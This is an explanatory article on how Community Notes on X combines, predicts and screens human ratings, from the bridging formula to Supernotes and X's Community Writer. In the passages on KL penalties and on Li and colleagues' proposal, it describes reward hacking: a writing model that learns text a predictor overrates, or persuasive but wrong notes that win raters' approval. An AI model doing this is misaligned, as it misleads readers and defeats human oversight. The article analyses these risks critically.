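# Predicting human ratings with models: replacing raters and the effect on output diversity

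## How human ratings are collected, combined and predicted

Many systems that publish or generate text depend on people's ratings of it. Raters may score a text, label it or choose between two versions. With enough past ratings, a developer can train a model to estimate how people would judge unrated text. Interest in these predicted ratings has grown because large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, now write text faster than people can rate it.

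The shortage is visible in Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X (formerly Twitter). Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, proposed letting language models write notes too, while leaving all the rating to people. One risk they listed was "rater overload", in which models could produce more notes than volunteers have time to judge. X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025. By mid-November, a single automated account had 1,143 published notes, according to Mantzarlis (2025) in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*. The team that runs the system, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), reported in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that its own AI writer produced 41%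 of all notes proposed in June 2026 and 52% of those shown to the public. Of the notes still without a verdict, 54% had fewer than ten ratings, roughly the minimum a note needs before it can appear.

### From a note to a status

To join Community Notes, a person needs an X account that is at least six months old, a phone number that X has verified and a clean record under the site's rules, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025). New contributors can only rate notes until their "rating impact" reaches 5, when they can also write them. This score rises when their rating of a note matches the note's final status and falls when it does not.

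Raters mark a note as Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful, which the scoring software codes as 1, 0.5 and 0. They can add tags that explain their choice, such as "Argumentative or biased language". The software then gives the note one of three statuses. A note with the status Currently Rated Helpful appears beneath the post for every user of X. Notes with the status Currently Rated Not Helpful or Needs More Ratings stay out of public view. Needs More Ratings is the status of every new note and of any note on which raters reach no consensus. Miller and colleagues give ten ratings as the effective minimum for a Helpful status and five for a Not Helpful one.

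Most notes proposed on X never get a verdict. The Decoder's *Meta's own supervisory body warns that Community Notes are no match* cites a study in which 87.7% of the notes proposed between January 2021 and January 2025 stayed at Needs More Ratings. A verdict can also change, because the software recomputes it as ratings come in. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) followed 437,396 notes up to July 2024. X displayed 10.0% of them, and 30.2% of the displayed notes later disappeared. Displaying a note draws in new raters. People who share the note writer's viewpoint add support, while opponents add negative ratings. Anyone who trains a model on these data therefore has to choose between a note's status at first display and its status some weeks later, which conflict for many of the displayed notes.

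### The bridging formula

Until 28 February 2022, a note appeared if at least 84% of its raters marked it helpful (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026, *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*). Contributors tended to approve notes from their own political side and reject notes from the other, so a side with enough raters could get a note shown without the other side's support.

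Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the replacement under the system's original name. It is a bridging algorithm, a scoring rule that favours notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree. Its core is a model of every single rating:

r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

Here r is the predicted rating of note n by rater u. The global term μ is the general tendency of all raters to answer "helpful", and i_u is the leniency of this rater. The terms f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoint. Their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The software infers these positions from which raters have agreed with each other in the past, without labels for who is on the left or the right. The note's intercept, i_n, is the approval that neither leniency nor viewpoint explains. This is the note's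 helpfulness score, and a score of at least 0.40 makes the note Currently Rated Helpful.

For example, let μ = 0.3 and let every rater have average leniency, so i_u = 0. Three raters have f_u = +1 and one has f_u = −1. Suppose the three all rate a note 1 and the other rater rates it 0. An exact fit requires 0.3 + i_n + f_n = 1 for the three and 0.3 + i_n − f_n = 0 for the other, so i_n = 0.20. Suppose the three rate another note 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and the other rater rates it 1. Replacing the right-hand sides with 0.67, the average of the three ratings, and 1 gives i_n = 0.53.

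| | Three raters at +1 | One rater at −1 | Plain average | f_n | i_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note with one-sided support | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Note with support on both sides | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | −0.17 | 0.53 |

The plain averages are identical, yet only the note with support on both sides clears 0.40. In this simplified case, the score is the midpoint between the two sides' average ratings, minus μ, so a side with one rater counts as much as a side with three. The value of μ used here was chosen for convenience. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) gives 0.17 for the full public data, which contains about 133 million ratings of 1.87 million notes by 1.15 million people. With 0.17, the two scores become 0.33 and 0.66, and the outcome is the same.

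The example leaves out regularisation, the penalties that pull every term towards zero when there is little data. In the 2022 version, the penalty on the intercepts was five times as heavy as the penalty on the viewpoint terms (0.15 against 0.03). This matters most when only one side has rated a note. If four raters at +1 all give a note 1 and nobody else rates it, the data determine only that i_n + f_n = 0.7. The penalties then split that sum in a ratio of one to five, which leaves i_n at about 0.12. That is far below the threshold, so the note still needs support from the other side.

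Wojcik and colleagues filtered the data twice. They first dropped notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten, then fitted the model and gave each note a provisional label. Next, they removed raters whose early ratings matched those labels less than 66% of the time, along with people whose own notes had fared badly, and fitted the model again. This second filter removed roughly half of the raters and half of the ratings. X has since added more safeguards, including, according to *Gaming Consensus* (2026), detection of groups that rate in concert and a waiting period for notes that look helpful at first. The upper cut-off for Not Helpful was −0.08 in the 2022 paper, but Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues put it at −0.05 in *Auditing the Auditors* (2026). According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), the formula still represents viewpoint as a single number, so it has no separate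 term for a dispute that cuts across the main divide.

Twitter's staff compared the bridging approach with voting in a survey in December 2021. People who saw notes picked by the bridging approach were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. For notes that passed the 84% rule, the figure was 22%. However, the team also used this survey to help choose among candidate algorithms, and an algorithm chosen this way tends to look better than it is. In a further survey in April 2022, the reduction was about 26%, but that set included notes somewhat below the display cut-off, and the staff did not repeat the comparison with voting. Like the designers, we find it plausible that bridging works better than voting, but these numbers are only part of the reason. The example above is stronger support, because a vote count cannot distinguish its two notes.

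Raters also adjust to the rule that combines their ratings. In September 2022 X made the right to write Community Notes depend on whether a person's ratings agreed with the eventual outcome. Alimohammadi and colleagues compared the months before and after. The share of raters on the majority side of the viewpoint scale rose from 58.4% to 63.1%, the minority share fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and people who had been rating before the change shifted more than newcomers did. The comparison cannot exclude other causes, but the pattern is what one would expect if some raters had begun to guess the outcome instead of giving their own opinion. To the extent that they did, a model trained on these ratings learns to predict raters' guesses about the outcome rather than their opinions.

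### Predicting a rating from the text

The bridging formula can predict ratings only for notes that already have some. Without ratings, i_n and f_n are zero, so every new note gets the same prediction. A model must take the text as input to estimate what people will think of it before anyone has seen it.

In the training of language models the usual tool is a reward model: a model trained on human ratings whose output serves as the score that another model learns to raise. Raters see a prompt and two answers, A and B, and pick the one they prefer. A neural network gives each answer a score, s_A and s_B, and the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, converts the gap between the scores into the probability of a choice:

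P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

When the two scores are equal, the predicted chance that a rater picks A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A leads by one point and 88% if A leads by two. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of −log P over those choices. Afterwards the network can score a single answer without comparing it to another. Christiano and colleagues used the method in 2017 to train simulated robots and game-playing programs from people's choices between short video clips. OpenAI later applied it to summaries and, in 2022, to the instruction-following models that preceded ChatGPT.

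The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding five points to both changes nothing. A high score therefore does not by itself mean that an answer is good enough to publish. A developer has to calibrate a threshold for that, whereas Community Notes has a fixed one at 0.40. The formula also has no term for the rater. If 70% of choices favour A, the fitted lead is 0.85 points, whether everybody leans mildly towards A or 70% firmly want A and 30% just as firmly want B. A standard reward model is trained on everyone's choices pooled together, so it behaves more like the plain average in the table than like i_n.

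A model that predicts ratings does not have to be trained on pairs. X has trained a small language model, ClaimOpinion, on the tags and outcomes of past notes. It estimates whether raters are likely to find a note helpful, based on whether the note addresses the claims in the post and avoids opinion.

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted or trained to rate texts in place of a person. It can work from written criteria without any ratings, consult sources and give reasons for its verdict, and a developer can change its standard by rewriting the prompt. But nobody knows how well its verdicts match those of any actual group of people until somebody checks them against human ratings. In practice judges and reward models overlap, because some judges also learn from human ratings. Miller and colleagues use one judge whose prompt includes 100 recent notes that raters accepted and 100 that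 raters turned down or that the system withdrew after poor ratings. Another is a version of Grok, the language model from X's sister company, with extra training to predict whether a note will reach Helpful status.

### Selection, training and the KL penalty

The simplest way to act on a predicted rating is to set a threshold and discard whatever falls below it. In best-of-n selection, a writing model produces n drafts and the developer keeps the one with the highest predicted rating, without changing the model itself. With three drafts, the one kept lies on average at the 75th percentile of the model's usual output, ranked by predicted rating. With 16 drafts it lies at the 94th, so each extra draft raises the percentile by less than the one before. The Community Writer, the AI writer that Miller's team operates, samples up to three drafts from each of two language models and keeps the draft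 from each that ClaimOpinion scores highest.

Reinforcement learning, by contrast, changes the writer. The model produces texts, the predictor scores them, and training makes high-scoring texts more probable next time. A predictor only approximates its raters. A writer that trains against it without restraint will sooner or later find texts that score well for reasons no person shares. Developers therefore usually add a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Training then maximises

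average score − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

where β is the weight of the penalty. In the ideal solution, the probability of each text is its starting probability multiplied by e^(score/β), rescaled so that everything sums to one. Take two drafts that the starting model writes equally often, and let one score a single point higher. At β = 1 the trained model writes the better-scoring draft 73% of the time. At β = 0.1 the odds in its favour are about 22,000 to 1, which is why the choice of β also bears on how varied the output stays.

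### Three uses of a predicted rating

Arguments about predicted ratings often slide between three uses that carry quite different risks.

A prediction can replace a rater's vote. In the one-sided case above, where only raters at +1 had voted, a model could predict the missing rating from someone at −1, and that prediction would enter the calculation of i_n. A simulated jury does this on a larger scale, with predicted ratings for a sample of real individuals. When predictions count as votes, an error by the model directly changes what the public sees. Community Notes does not let AI writers or their scoring models vote. Li and colleagues made human rating the condition of their whole proposal, and the system that X built follows it.

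A prediction can instead decide which texts raters see. The Community Writer estimates which posts are likely to earn a Helpful note before it drafts anything, screens the drafts before submission, and withdraws a note if its first few ratings are bad enough. People still cast every vote on the notes that get through. But a draft that the screen discards never receives a human rating, so nobody learns whether raters would have liked it, and there is no rating to help correct the screen.

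The remaining use of predicted ratings is as a target for training a writing model. Li and colleagues call this Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback (RLCF). They suggest predicting how various types of user would rate a note, using those predictions to calculate the note's expected intercept, and rewarding the model for a high one. That would restore the viewpoint term that a pooled reward model lacks. The Community Writer already includes a custom Grok that its developers trained on what people had previously found helpful, but they do not describe the training in enough detail to show how closely it follows RLCF. The predictor's mistakes affect screening only when they happen to arise in the drafts, whereas training makes the model more likely to produce text that the predictor overrates. This shift affects every later text, whether or not anyone scores it.

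An objection to one of these uses may not apply to another. Someone can consistently trust a model to weed out hopeless drafts without counting its ratings as votes, as the Community Writer's developers do.

### Measuring how alike texts are

Critics say that selecting texts by predicted ratings, or training models on those ratings, reduces output diversity, which is the degree to which texts produced for the same task differ in wording, content or viewpoint. Researchers can measure diversity within one prompt, by sampling a model many times on the same request, or across a collection, by comparing texts from many requests or many writers. The two measures can give different results. For example, a model might write five distinct notes on one post, while all its notes across the site open with the same phrase and cite the same few outlets. Homogenisation is a fall in diversity across a whole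 collection. Mode collapse is a narrower term for when a trained model's output concentrates on a few high-scoring answers.

A common lexical measure is distinct-n, the number of different n-word sequences in a set of texts divided by the total number of n-word sequences. "The photo is from 2019" and "The photo is from 2021" together contain eight two-word sequences, five of them different, so their distinct-2 is 0.63. "This picture was taken in 2019" and "The photo dates from 2019" make the same claim but share no two-word sequence, so they score 1. Distinct-n also falls as texts get longer, because common phrases recur, so a fair comparison needs samples of equal length.

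Semantic measures are meant to compare the claims themselves. A language model converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The researcher then averages the distance, usually the cosine distance, between all pairs. This would correctly place the two sentences about 2019 close together. It would probably also place the 2019 and 2021 sentences close together, even though they contradict each other, because embeddings tend to reflect topic more strongly than the point in dispute.

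Both measures may therefore miss differences in viewpoint. For Community Notes, researchers can instead use the ratings to measure the spread of f_n across notes. Bertani and colleagues tracked this spread from July 2021 to September 2022 and found that notes split less sharply into two camps after the bridging algorithm was introduced. They interpreted this as a decline in polarisation, but a researcher looking for homogenisation could interpret it as a loss of viewpoint diversity. The change began more than three years before X admitted its first AI writer.

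## The case for letting predicted ratings replace some raters

*Supernotes* (De, Bakker and colleagues, 2025) reports that X never displayed a note on 91% of the posts for which someone had proposed one. The November 2024 preprint gave that figure too, but it also put the share of posts with a displayed note at 12.5%, and the two shares add up to 103.5%. The published version keeps only the 91%. Other data don't resolve the discrepancy. Chuai and colleagues found that X displayed 10.0% of notes, and in October 2024 there were about 1.7 notes for every post that had any, so displayed notes could have covered anything up to about 17% of the posts with proposed notes. We can therefore say only that X displayed no note on roughly nine in ten of these posts.

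Notes that succeed often arrive late. The review by Mohammadi and colleagues cites research in which a note took 15 hours on average to appear, and by then the post had typically reached 80% of its audience. A trained model can estimate hundreds of ratings in seconds. The data to train it already exist because X publishes every rating, and the archive grew from 78.8 million ratings in October 2024 to about 133 million in June 2025.

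Supporters of predicted votes can also point to the problems of relying on volunteers. Volunteers choose which notes to rate, and *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) argues that their aversion to effort puts the whole system at risk. Mohammadi and colleagues describe simulations in which even a small fraction of low-quality raters kept helpful notes from ever appearing. Nobody can mobilise a randomly drawn jury of predicted raters, and it casts as many votes on a tedious note as on a famous one.

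More votes would not produce a verdict for every note, however. According to figures from Miller and colleagues, 46% of the notes without a verdict already have ten ratings or more. Among human-written notes with at least ten ratings or a verdict, 10.4% are rated Helpful and 9.0% Not Helpful. The remaining four-fifths have enough votes but too little agreement. Predicted votes could bring an early verdict for notes that few people have seen, but when people have read a note and disagreed about it, someone has to write a better one. Supernotes is an attempt both to predict votes and to write better notes.

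### Predicting individuals instead of an average

The bridging algorithm can make little use of a predicted vote unless the vote belongs to somebody with a viewpoint. The idea of a jury made of such votes goes back to *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022), which addressed a different problem, detecting abusive comments. In its data, 17,280 people rated 107,620 social media comments for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 4, with five raters per comment. With the scale reduced to toxic or not toxic, raters disagreed with each other 35.9% of the time.

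A conventional classifier learns one answer per comment, and that answer tends to follow the largest group of raters. Gordon and colleagues instead predicted how each rater in the dataset would rate a new comment. Their network combines the text with the rater's gender, race, political affiliation and other group memberships, and with a numerical profile it learns for that person. The system's operator then specifies the makeup of a jury, for example six conservatives and six liberals. The software draws many juries with that makeup, averages the predicted ratings within each, and reports the median of those averages.

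On comments not used in training, the model's predictions of single ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a conventional model and 0.81 for a version given the raters' groups but not their identities. About two-thirds of the improvement over the conventional model therefore came from using raters' identities. The conventional model was also much less accurate for Black raters (off by 1.12) than for Asian raters (0.83), but the model that used identities was almost equally accurate for both (0.65 and 0.62).

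Whole juries were easier to predict than single people. Across 550 panels of ten raters, the error in the panel's average was 0.27, against 0.41 for the conventional model. This supports replacement because a system that publishes notes uses the panel's verdict, so mistakes about individual members are tolerable if they cancel out. If the ten errors had been independent, averaging would have reduced the individual error of 0.61 to roughly 0.2. Some of the error was evidently common to the whole panel, and adding jurors would not remove it.

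Gordon and colleagues also asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries. The 16 usable juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White members among the original raters, and they changed 14% of the classifications. The study showed that the choice of raters affects a substantial number of outcomes, though it did not establish that the new classifications were better. Developers who train on pooled ratings also make this choice, usually without noticing.

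### How Supernotes works

De and colleagues applied this approach to Community Notes. They suspected that useful notes fail because they sound partisan or give only part of the relevant context. In one example, a post claimed that President Biden had promised to cancel medical debt if re-elected. One note said that he lacked the authority and linked to a Supreme Court ruling on student loans. Another said much the same in a more combative tone, and a third pointed to a plan to remove medical debt from credit reports. None had reached Helpful status. The Supernote combined the ruling and the plan in two neutral sentences.

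To produce such a text, De and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, the post and a varying selection of its existing notes. They used only notes that called the post misleading and still had the status Needs More Ratings. The prompt also included each note's ratings and tags so far. The model wrote 100 candidates for each post, with settings that favoured variety.

Automatic checks then removed candidates that were biased, speculative or longer than 280 characters, or that had a broken link or one that was not in any of the original notes. Invalid links were the most common fault, at 8%, compared with 22% when the older GPT-3.5 Turbo generated the candidates.

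The next stage predicts how individual raters would judge each candidate. An embedding model converts the post into 512 numbers and the note into another 512. Two more numbers represent the rater, the leniency i_u and the viewpoint f_u from the bridging algorithm. A ten-layer neural network takes these 1,026 numbers and returns the probabilities that the rater would choose Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful. De and colleagues used 2.1 million ratings of English notes from 2023 onwards. They trained the network on the earliest 80%, tuned it on the next 10% and tested it on the last 10%, so the test resembled real use, where the model has to predict future ratings.

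The two-number description requires only a voting record, so any rater who has one can serve as a juror. But two raters with the same leniency and viewpoint get identical predictions for every note, even if one is a nurse and the note is about vaccines. Gordon and colleagues had a more detailed profile of each person. X uses a single number for viewpoint "to avoid overfitting", according to *Two Fault Lines*, and expects to add more as its data grow.

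For each candidate, the software draws a random jury from all the raters in the Community Notes data and predicts every juror's rating. It then applies the bridging formula, which one can rearrange as

r − μ − i_u = i_n + f_u·f_n

Once the network has supplied r, the software has every value on the left-hand side of the formula. Plotted against the jurors' viewpoints f_u, the left-hand side follows a straight line with slope f_n. The software fits this line by least squares, and its height at f_u = 0 is i_n, the candidate's helpfulness score. The candidate with the highest score becomes the Supernote. In the live system that De and colleagues describe, the software would display the Supernote if it was more helpful than the existing notes, so predicted votes would do the raters' job.

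### Why the jury's ratings are drawn at random

The network gives three probabilities per juror, but the formula takes only one rating. The most likely rating is a bad choice.

Suppose the network gives every juror a 50% chance of rating a note Helpful, 20% Somewhat Helpful and 30% Not Helpful. With the usual values of 1, 0.5 and 0, the expected rating is 0.60. For a second note, the probabilities are 90%, 5% and 5%, and the expected rating is 0.93. If the software takes the most likely rating, every juror gives both notes a 1, so the divisive note scores the same as the popular one. If it draws each rating at random according to the probabilities, the averages are near 0.60 and 0.93.

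Using the likeliest rating also inflates scores in general, because Helpful is the most common rating, making up 59.6% of the ratings in the archive used by *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*. In the tests by De and colleagues, the average gap between the predicted helpfulness score and the score from real ratings was 0.16 with the likeliest rating and 0.09 with random draws. Random draws depend on calibration, meaning that ratings to which the network assigns a 70% probability must occur about 70% of the time. De and colleagues found that their network was calibrated. Since a least-squares fit is linear in the ratings, they could also have entered each juror's expected rating, which would give the same score on average as random draws, with less noise.

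An average error of 0.09 is still large when the threshold for display is 0.40. A note with a true score of 0.35 could easily pass when scored on predicted votes.

### How well the predictions held up

For single ratings, the network reached an AUC of 0.85. For a given label, AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher probability of that label to a randomly chosen rating that has it than to a randomly chosen rating that doesn't, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. It is not the percentage of predictions that are correct. Simpler models did worse, with 0.78 for a random forest and a little over 0.70 for two linear models.

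De and colleagues then tested the jury on a random sample of 2,000 notes from the test period. The note it scored highest on a post was also the top note by real ratings 70% of the time, 1.94 times the rate of random guessing. It picked the top note 76% of the time for posts with two notes and 73% for those with three, but only 49% for those with four or more. The jury is probably less accurate on Supernote candidates, because 100 drafts by one model from the same material usually differ less from each other than notes by different volunteers do.

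In the main experiment, De and colleagues tested the finished Supernotes on 42 adults in the United States, half of them left-leaning and half right-leaning. Each participant saw 12 posts from a pool of 100. Every post came with its Supernote and its best existing note, unlabelled and in random order. Participants preferred the Supernote 75.2% of the time, and 68.9% of the time when they had rated both notes Helpful. Supernotes had an average rating of 0.76 on the scale from 0 to 1, against 0.58 for the existing notes, and also did better on sources, clarity, coverage, context and neutrality.

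This is good evidence that the method produces notes people like, but much weaker evidence for letting the jury decide what to publish. The researchers included a post only if the jury had scored its Supernote above 0.40 and above the best existing note, so every Supernote in the experiment would have qualified for display on predicted votes. When De and colleagues calculated helpfulness scores from the participants' own ratings, the Supernotes averaged 0.32 and the existing notes 0.24. The confidence interval for the Supernotes was narrow (0.31 to 0.33), which implies that most of the 100 fell short of 0.40.

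Some of that shortfall may be an artefact. Each post had only about five participants, so the bridging algorithm's penalties would have lowered the scores, and the participants were paid recruits instead of Community Notes contributors. But this procedure would also be expected to overpredict, because the highest of 100 predicted scores tends to be partly a lucky error. The experiment doesn't estimate how many good notes the jury would have rejected, because those notes never entered the pool.

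A smaller follow-up measured what the scoring stage contributes. Twenty participants compared Supernotes with randomly chosen candidates from the same 100-draft process, on 40 posts with ten choices per post. They preferred the Supernote 61.5% of the time, with a confidence interval from 57% to 66%. When both texts drew on the same set of original notes, the figure was 59.1% and the lower bound was 50%, so the advantage is less certain. The random drafts had not gone through the automatic checks, but broken links cannot account for the result. If 8% of the drafts had a bad link and always lost, and the remaining comparisons were even, participants would have preferred the Supernote 54% of the time.

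The two experiments allow a rough estimate of how much of the improvement came from having a language model merge the notes and how much came from choosing among the drafts. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a win rate of 75.2% corresponds to a lead of 1.11 points and 61.5% to a lead of 0.47. The difference of 0.64 suggests that an unscored draft would have beaten the best existing note about 65% of the time. If both groups of participants had similar tastes and saw comparable posts, merging accounted for more than half of the improvement and choosing among the drafts for the rest.

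### Language models in the role of raters

The simulated jury learns from an archive of real votes. Other researchers have tried to do without an archive by asking a language model to play a rater. Costabile, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Potential of Generative Agents in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking*, created 50 of these agents. They gave each an age, gender, ethnicity, education and set of political views based on participants in an earlier 200-person study. Ten agents judged each of 70 political and social statements from 2022. An agent first picked the most relevant web page from a list, then read a summary of it and filled in the questionnaire that the human participants had used.

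Costabile and colleagues ran the experiment with three small open models released in 2023 and 2024. The Llama 3.1 8B agents' combined verdict of true or false matched that of professional fact-checkers on 67 of the 70 statements, compared with 63 for the Mistral agents and 62 for both the Gemma 2 agents and the human crowd. On the fact-checkers' full six-level scale, the Llama agents got 41 right and the human crowd got 33. Llama's five-statement lead over the crowd on true-or-false verdicts could easily be chance. The fact-checkers' verdicts may also have been in the models' training data, since all three models were released after 2022.

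The clearest difference between the agents and people was that the agents agreed with each other much more. On the true-or-false question, the agents scored between 0.85 and 0.93 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, while the people scored 0.15. Changing an agent's age or politics made little difference to its answers. Costabile and colleagues count this as an advantage because they see it as a sign of less bias, and they may be right when the task is to decide whether a statement is true.

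It would be a serious defect for Community Notes if simulated raters on the left and right gave the same answers. Then f_n would be close to zero for every note and i_n would be little more than an average, so the simulated jury would pass a note that real raters on one side reject. These agents are better understood as one fact-checker consulted ten times than as a prediction of ten people's votes, so Costabile and colleagues tested them against experts, not against the individuals whose profiles they were given.

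*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) gave the model examples of each person's past judgments to make its predictions more individual. The predictions were well above chance, but not significantly better than always guessing that person's most common answer. This result also bears on Supernotes, where De and colleagues compared their network with a baseline that gives the same answer for everyone. A baseline that used each rater's leniency and ignored the note would have been harder to beat, and would have shown how much of the 0.85 comes from the note's text.

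### What followed on X

The models in these experiments are now old, and a developer could build a simulated jury on much stronger ones. On X, though, newer models have been used to write and screen notes. Two results are the Community Writer and the Collaborative Notes feature, which *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) examines. As in Supernotes, an AI drafts a note from the post, the comments and the existing notes, but in Collaborative Notes contributors' ratings decide whether the note appears. In a field test on X, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) found that real raters scored notes by a language model higher than notes by people.

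A simulated jury has not had a comparable test. The jury in Supernotes never decided what appeared on X, and in September 2026 Miller and colleagues still describe Supernotes as evaluated offline with recruited participants. Its four designers did not press for a live trial of predicted votes either. All four also co-wrote the paper by Li and colleagues, which appeared seven months after the Supernotes preprint and leaves the decision on every note to human raters, on the grounds that trust in the system depends on it.

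## The case for leaving the decision to people and using predictions to filter

Li and colleagues argue that trust in Community Notes depends on who evaluates a note, not on who drafts it. Large parts of the public distrust professional fact-checkers. A note on X can still persuade sceptical readers because people who usually disagree have approved it, and that approval means the same whether a volunteer or a language model wrote the draft. If a model approved the notes instead, Community Notes could turn into another form of top-down fact-checking. They therefore want people and models to write notes for a single pool that only people rate.

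They also expect human and model writers to complement each other. Models can search and summarise published sources for far more posts than volunteers can cover. People are better at handling breaking news and niche subjects, and can often tell how readers will take a post.

The premise about trust is plausible, but Li and colleagues do not test it. The nearest evidence is about what a note contains. A 2024 study by Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs, summarised by Miller and colleagues, found that people trust a fact-check written for the specific post more than a generic warning flag. Testing the premise would require showing readers the same note with different accounts of who wrote it and who approved it.

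Li and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in human-only rating. The first is that raters can only stop the errors they notice, and a model that learns to win their approval may learn to write persuasive notes that are wrong. They suggest having one model attack a note's evidence and another defend it while the human rater judges between them. The second weakness is that raters' time is scarce. To save it, they propose a screening layer that would use predictions to narrow the pool before people choose. It would pick the posts most in need of attention, group near-identical notes and pass a varied few to the raters.

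### How X admits AI writers

X announced the scheme on 1 July 2025 with the slogan "AI helping humans. Humans still in charge", according to The Week's *A new era for fact checking on social media* (2025). Developers connect their programs through the AI Note Writer API, which lets them fetch posts, score drafts, submit and delete notes, and read the ratings. The rating form labels notes from AI writers.

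As Miller and colleagues describe, a new AI writer must first pass a trial on its 50 most recent notes. At least 95% must have working links, and a classifier must find at least 98% free of harassment and abuse. The last check uses ClaimOpinion, X's predictor of helpfulness. At least 30% of the trial notes must score above the 20th percentile of notes that reached Helpful status, and no more than 30% may score below the 5th percentile. Of the 65 accounts that began the trial, 32 published notes, five failed the ClaimOpinion check, and the rest either submitted too few notes or passed but never published.

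An admitted writer receives a daily quota that depends on its hit rate:

hit rate = (Helpful − Not Helpful) / all notes

The main version of this calculation covers 14 days and leaves out notes with no verdict and fewer than ten ratings, so a writer isn't penalized for covering little-seen posts. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, 15% allows 200 and 20% allows the maximum of 500. Human writers average 1.4% on a similar count, which would limit an AI writer to five notes a day.

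The API also controls which posts an AI writer can work on. It sorts them into four feeds by how strongly users have signalled that a post may be misleading, either by requesting a note or by asking Grok whether the post is true. The smallest feed has about 430 posts a day and the largest about 24,400. Posts reach the largest feed soonest, but few of them will get a Helpful note. To use the largest feed, a writer needs at least 100 more Helpful than Not Helpful notes in the past 90 days. A writer can therefore get access to the most posts only if it predicts well which notes people will approve.

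### The stages of the Community Writer

The Community Writer is the largest user of the API. Its designers all work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, but they run it outside the company's internal systems, with the same access and quota rules as any other AI writer. Six of its components screen posts, drafts or published notes:

| Component | What it estimates | Basis of the estimate | What it does |
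|---|---|---|---|
| Notable Post Model | Whether a post will get a Helpful note from any writer | Past posts from the feeds and their outcomes | Drops posts before drafting |
| ClaimOpinion | Whether raters will find a note helpful | Tags and statuses of past notes | Picks one of up to three drafts from each writing model |
| Helpfulness Rejector | Whether a note will reach Helpful status on this post | Extra training of Grok on Community Notes data | Discards drafts |
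| Recent Context Rejector | Whether a draft repeats a recent failure | 200 of the Community Writer's own past notes, placed in the prompt | Discards drafts |
| Screenshot Rejector | Whether the cited pages support the note's claims about a picture or video | Images of the post and its sources | Discards drafts |
| Deletion Model | What status a published note will end with | Early ratings of past notes | Withdraws notes |

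The Notable Post Model is a small neural network whose inputs include a post's views, likes and reposts, an embedding of its text, and the author's followers and history of receiving notes. It learns from posts with notes written by humans or AI. Notes on posts with few views rarely collect enough ratings, so the model also learns to skip those posts. It can therefore filter out a false claim with a small audience even if a good note on it would be easy to write.

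Two writing models then research the post, with access to the web and public content on X. Grok 4.20 is a general model that works from detailed instructions. CN Grok was specially trained for this task and needs only a short prompt. It also receives the sources that users most often suggested when they requested a note. Either model can decline to write a note if the post seems accurate or there is too little evidence.

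ClaimOpinion chooses the best draft from each model, and the rejectors then check those drafts. The Helpfulness Rejector is stricter on the larger feeds, where users have shown less demand for a note. The Screenshot Rejector depends least on predicted approval of all the components. For example, if a note claims that a photograph is old, the screenshot of the cited page must contain exactly the same photograph. If both models' drafts pass, the Community Writer submits the one by CN Grok, and on a random 10% of posts it may also submit the other.

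After a writer submits a note, the Deletion Model checks its ratings every 60 seconds. The model applies logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, to the numbers of ratings and tags of each type. The API splits these numbers into three groups by the raters' position on the viewpoint scale, so the model can distinguish between early support from one side and from both. Its designers trained it on snapshots from the first 30 ratings of past notes because complete sets of ratings would have included information that the model does not have when it is used. It can delete a note after three or four ratings if its confidence is high, and the threshold is lower from the fifth rating onwards. A deleted note still counts in the denominator of the hit rate, but the writer avoids the further penalty for a Not Helpful verdict.

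If the Community Writer processed a post within 45 minutes of publication, it may reconsider the post later, when there is more information. It may also draft a revision if one of its notes has not reached Helpful status after one hour, and again if the note has not reached it after three. A further screen, the Revision Rejector, lets the new version through only if it differs enough from the original.

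### What is known about CN Grok

Post-training is further training that adapts a general model to particular work. Miller and colleagues report that CN Grok's post-training used Community Notes data to improve the model's research, judgment and presentation. They have released the prompts for both writing models and all the rejectors, and the training code for the Notable Post Model and the Deletion Model. The training code for ClaimOpinion is also public.

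They do not describe how they trained CN Grok. It may have learned by imitating successful notes, by reinforcement learning against predicted ratings, or by both. If there was a reward, they do not say whether it was a note's final status, its helpfulness score or the predicted ratings of people with different viewpoints, as in RLCF. They also do not give the amount of training data or mention a KL penalty. They leave out similar details about the Helpfulness Rejector.

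These details affect how much the rejector is likely to catch. A model that imitates successful notes will probably stay close to what people have written, whereas reinforcement learning rewards any feature that the predictor overrates. If CN Grok and the Helpfulness Rejector learned from the same ratings, they may also make the same mistakes. CN Grok could then produce a misleading style of note that the rejector has learned to approve. Human raters might still stop these notes, but they could also be misled, since they supplied the ratings.

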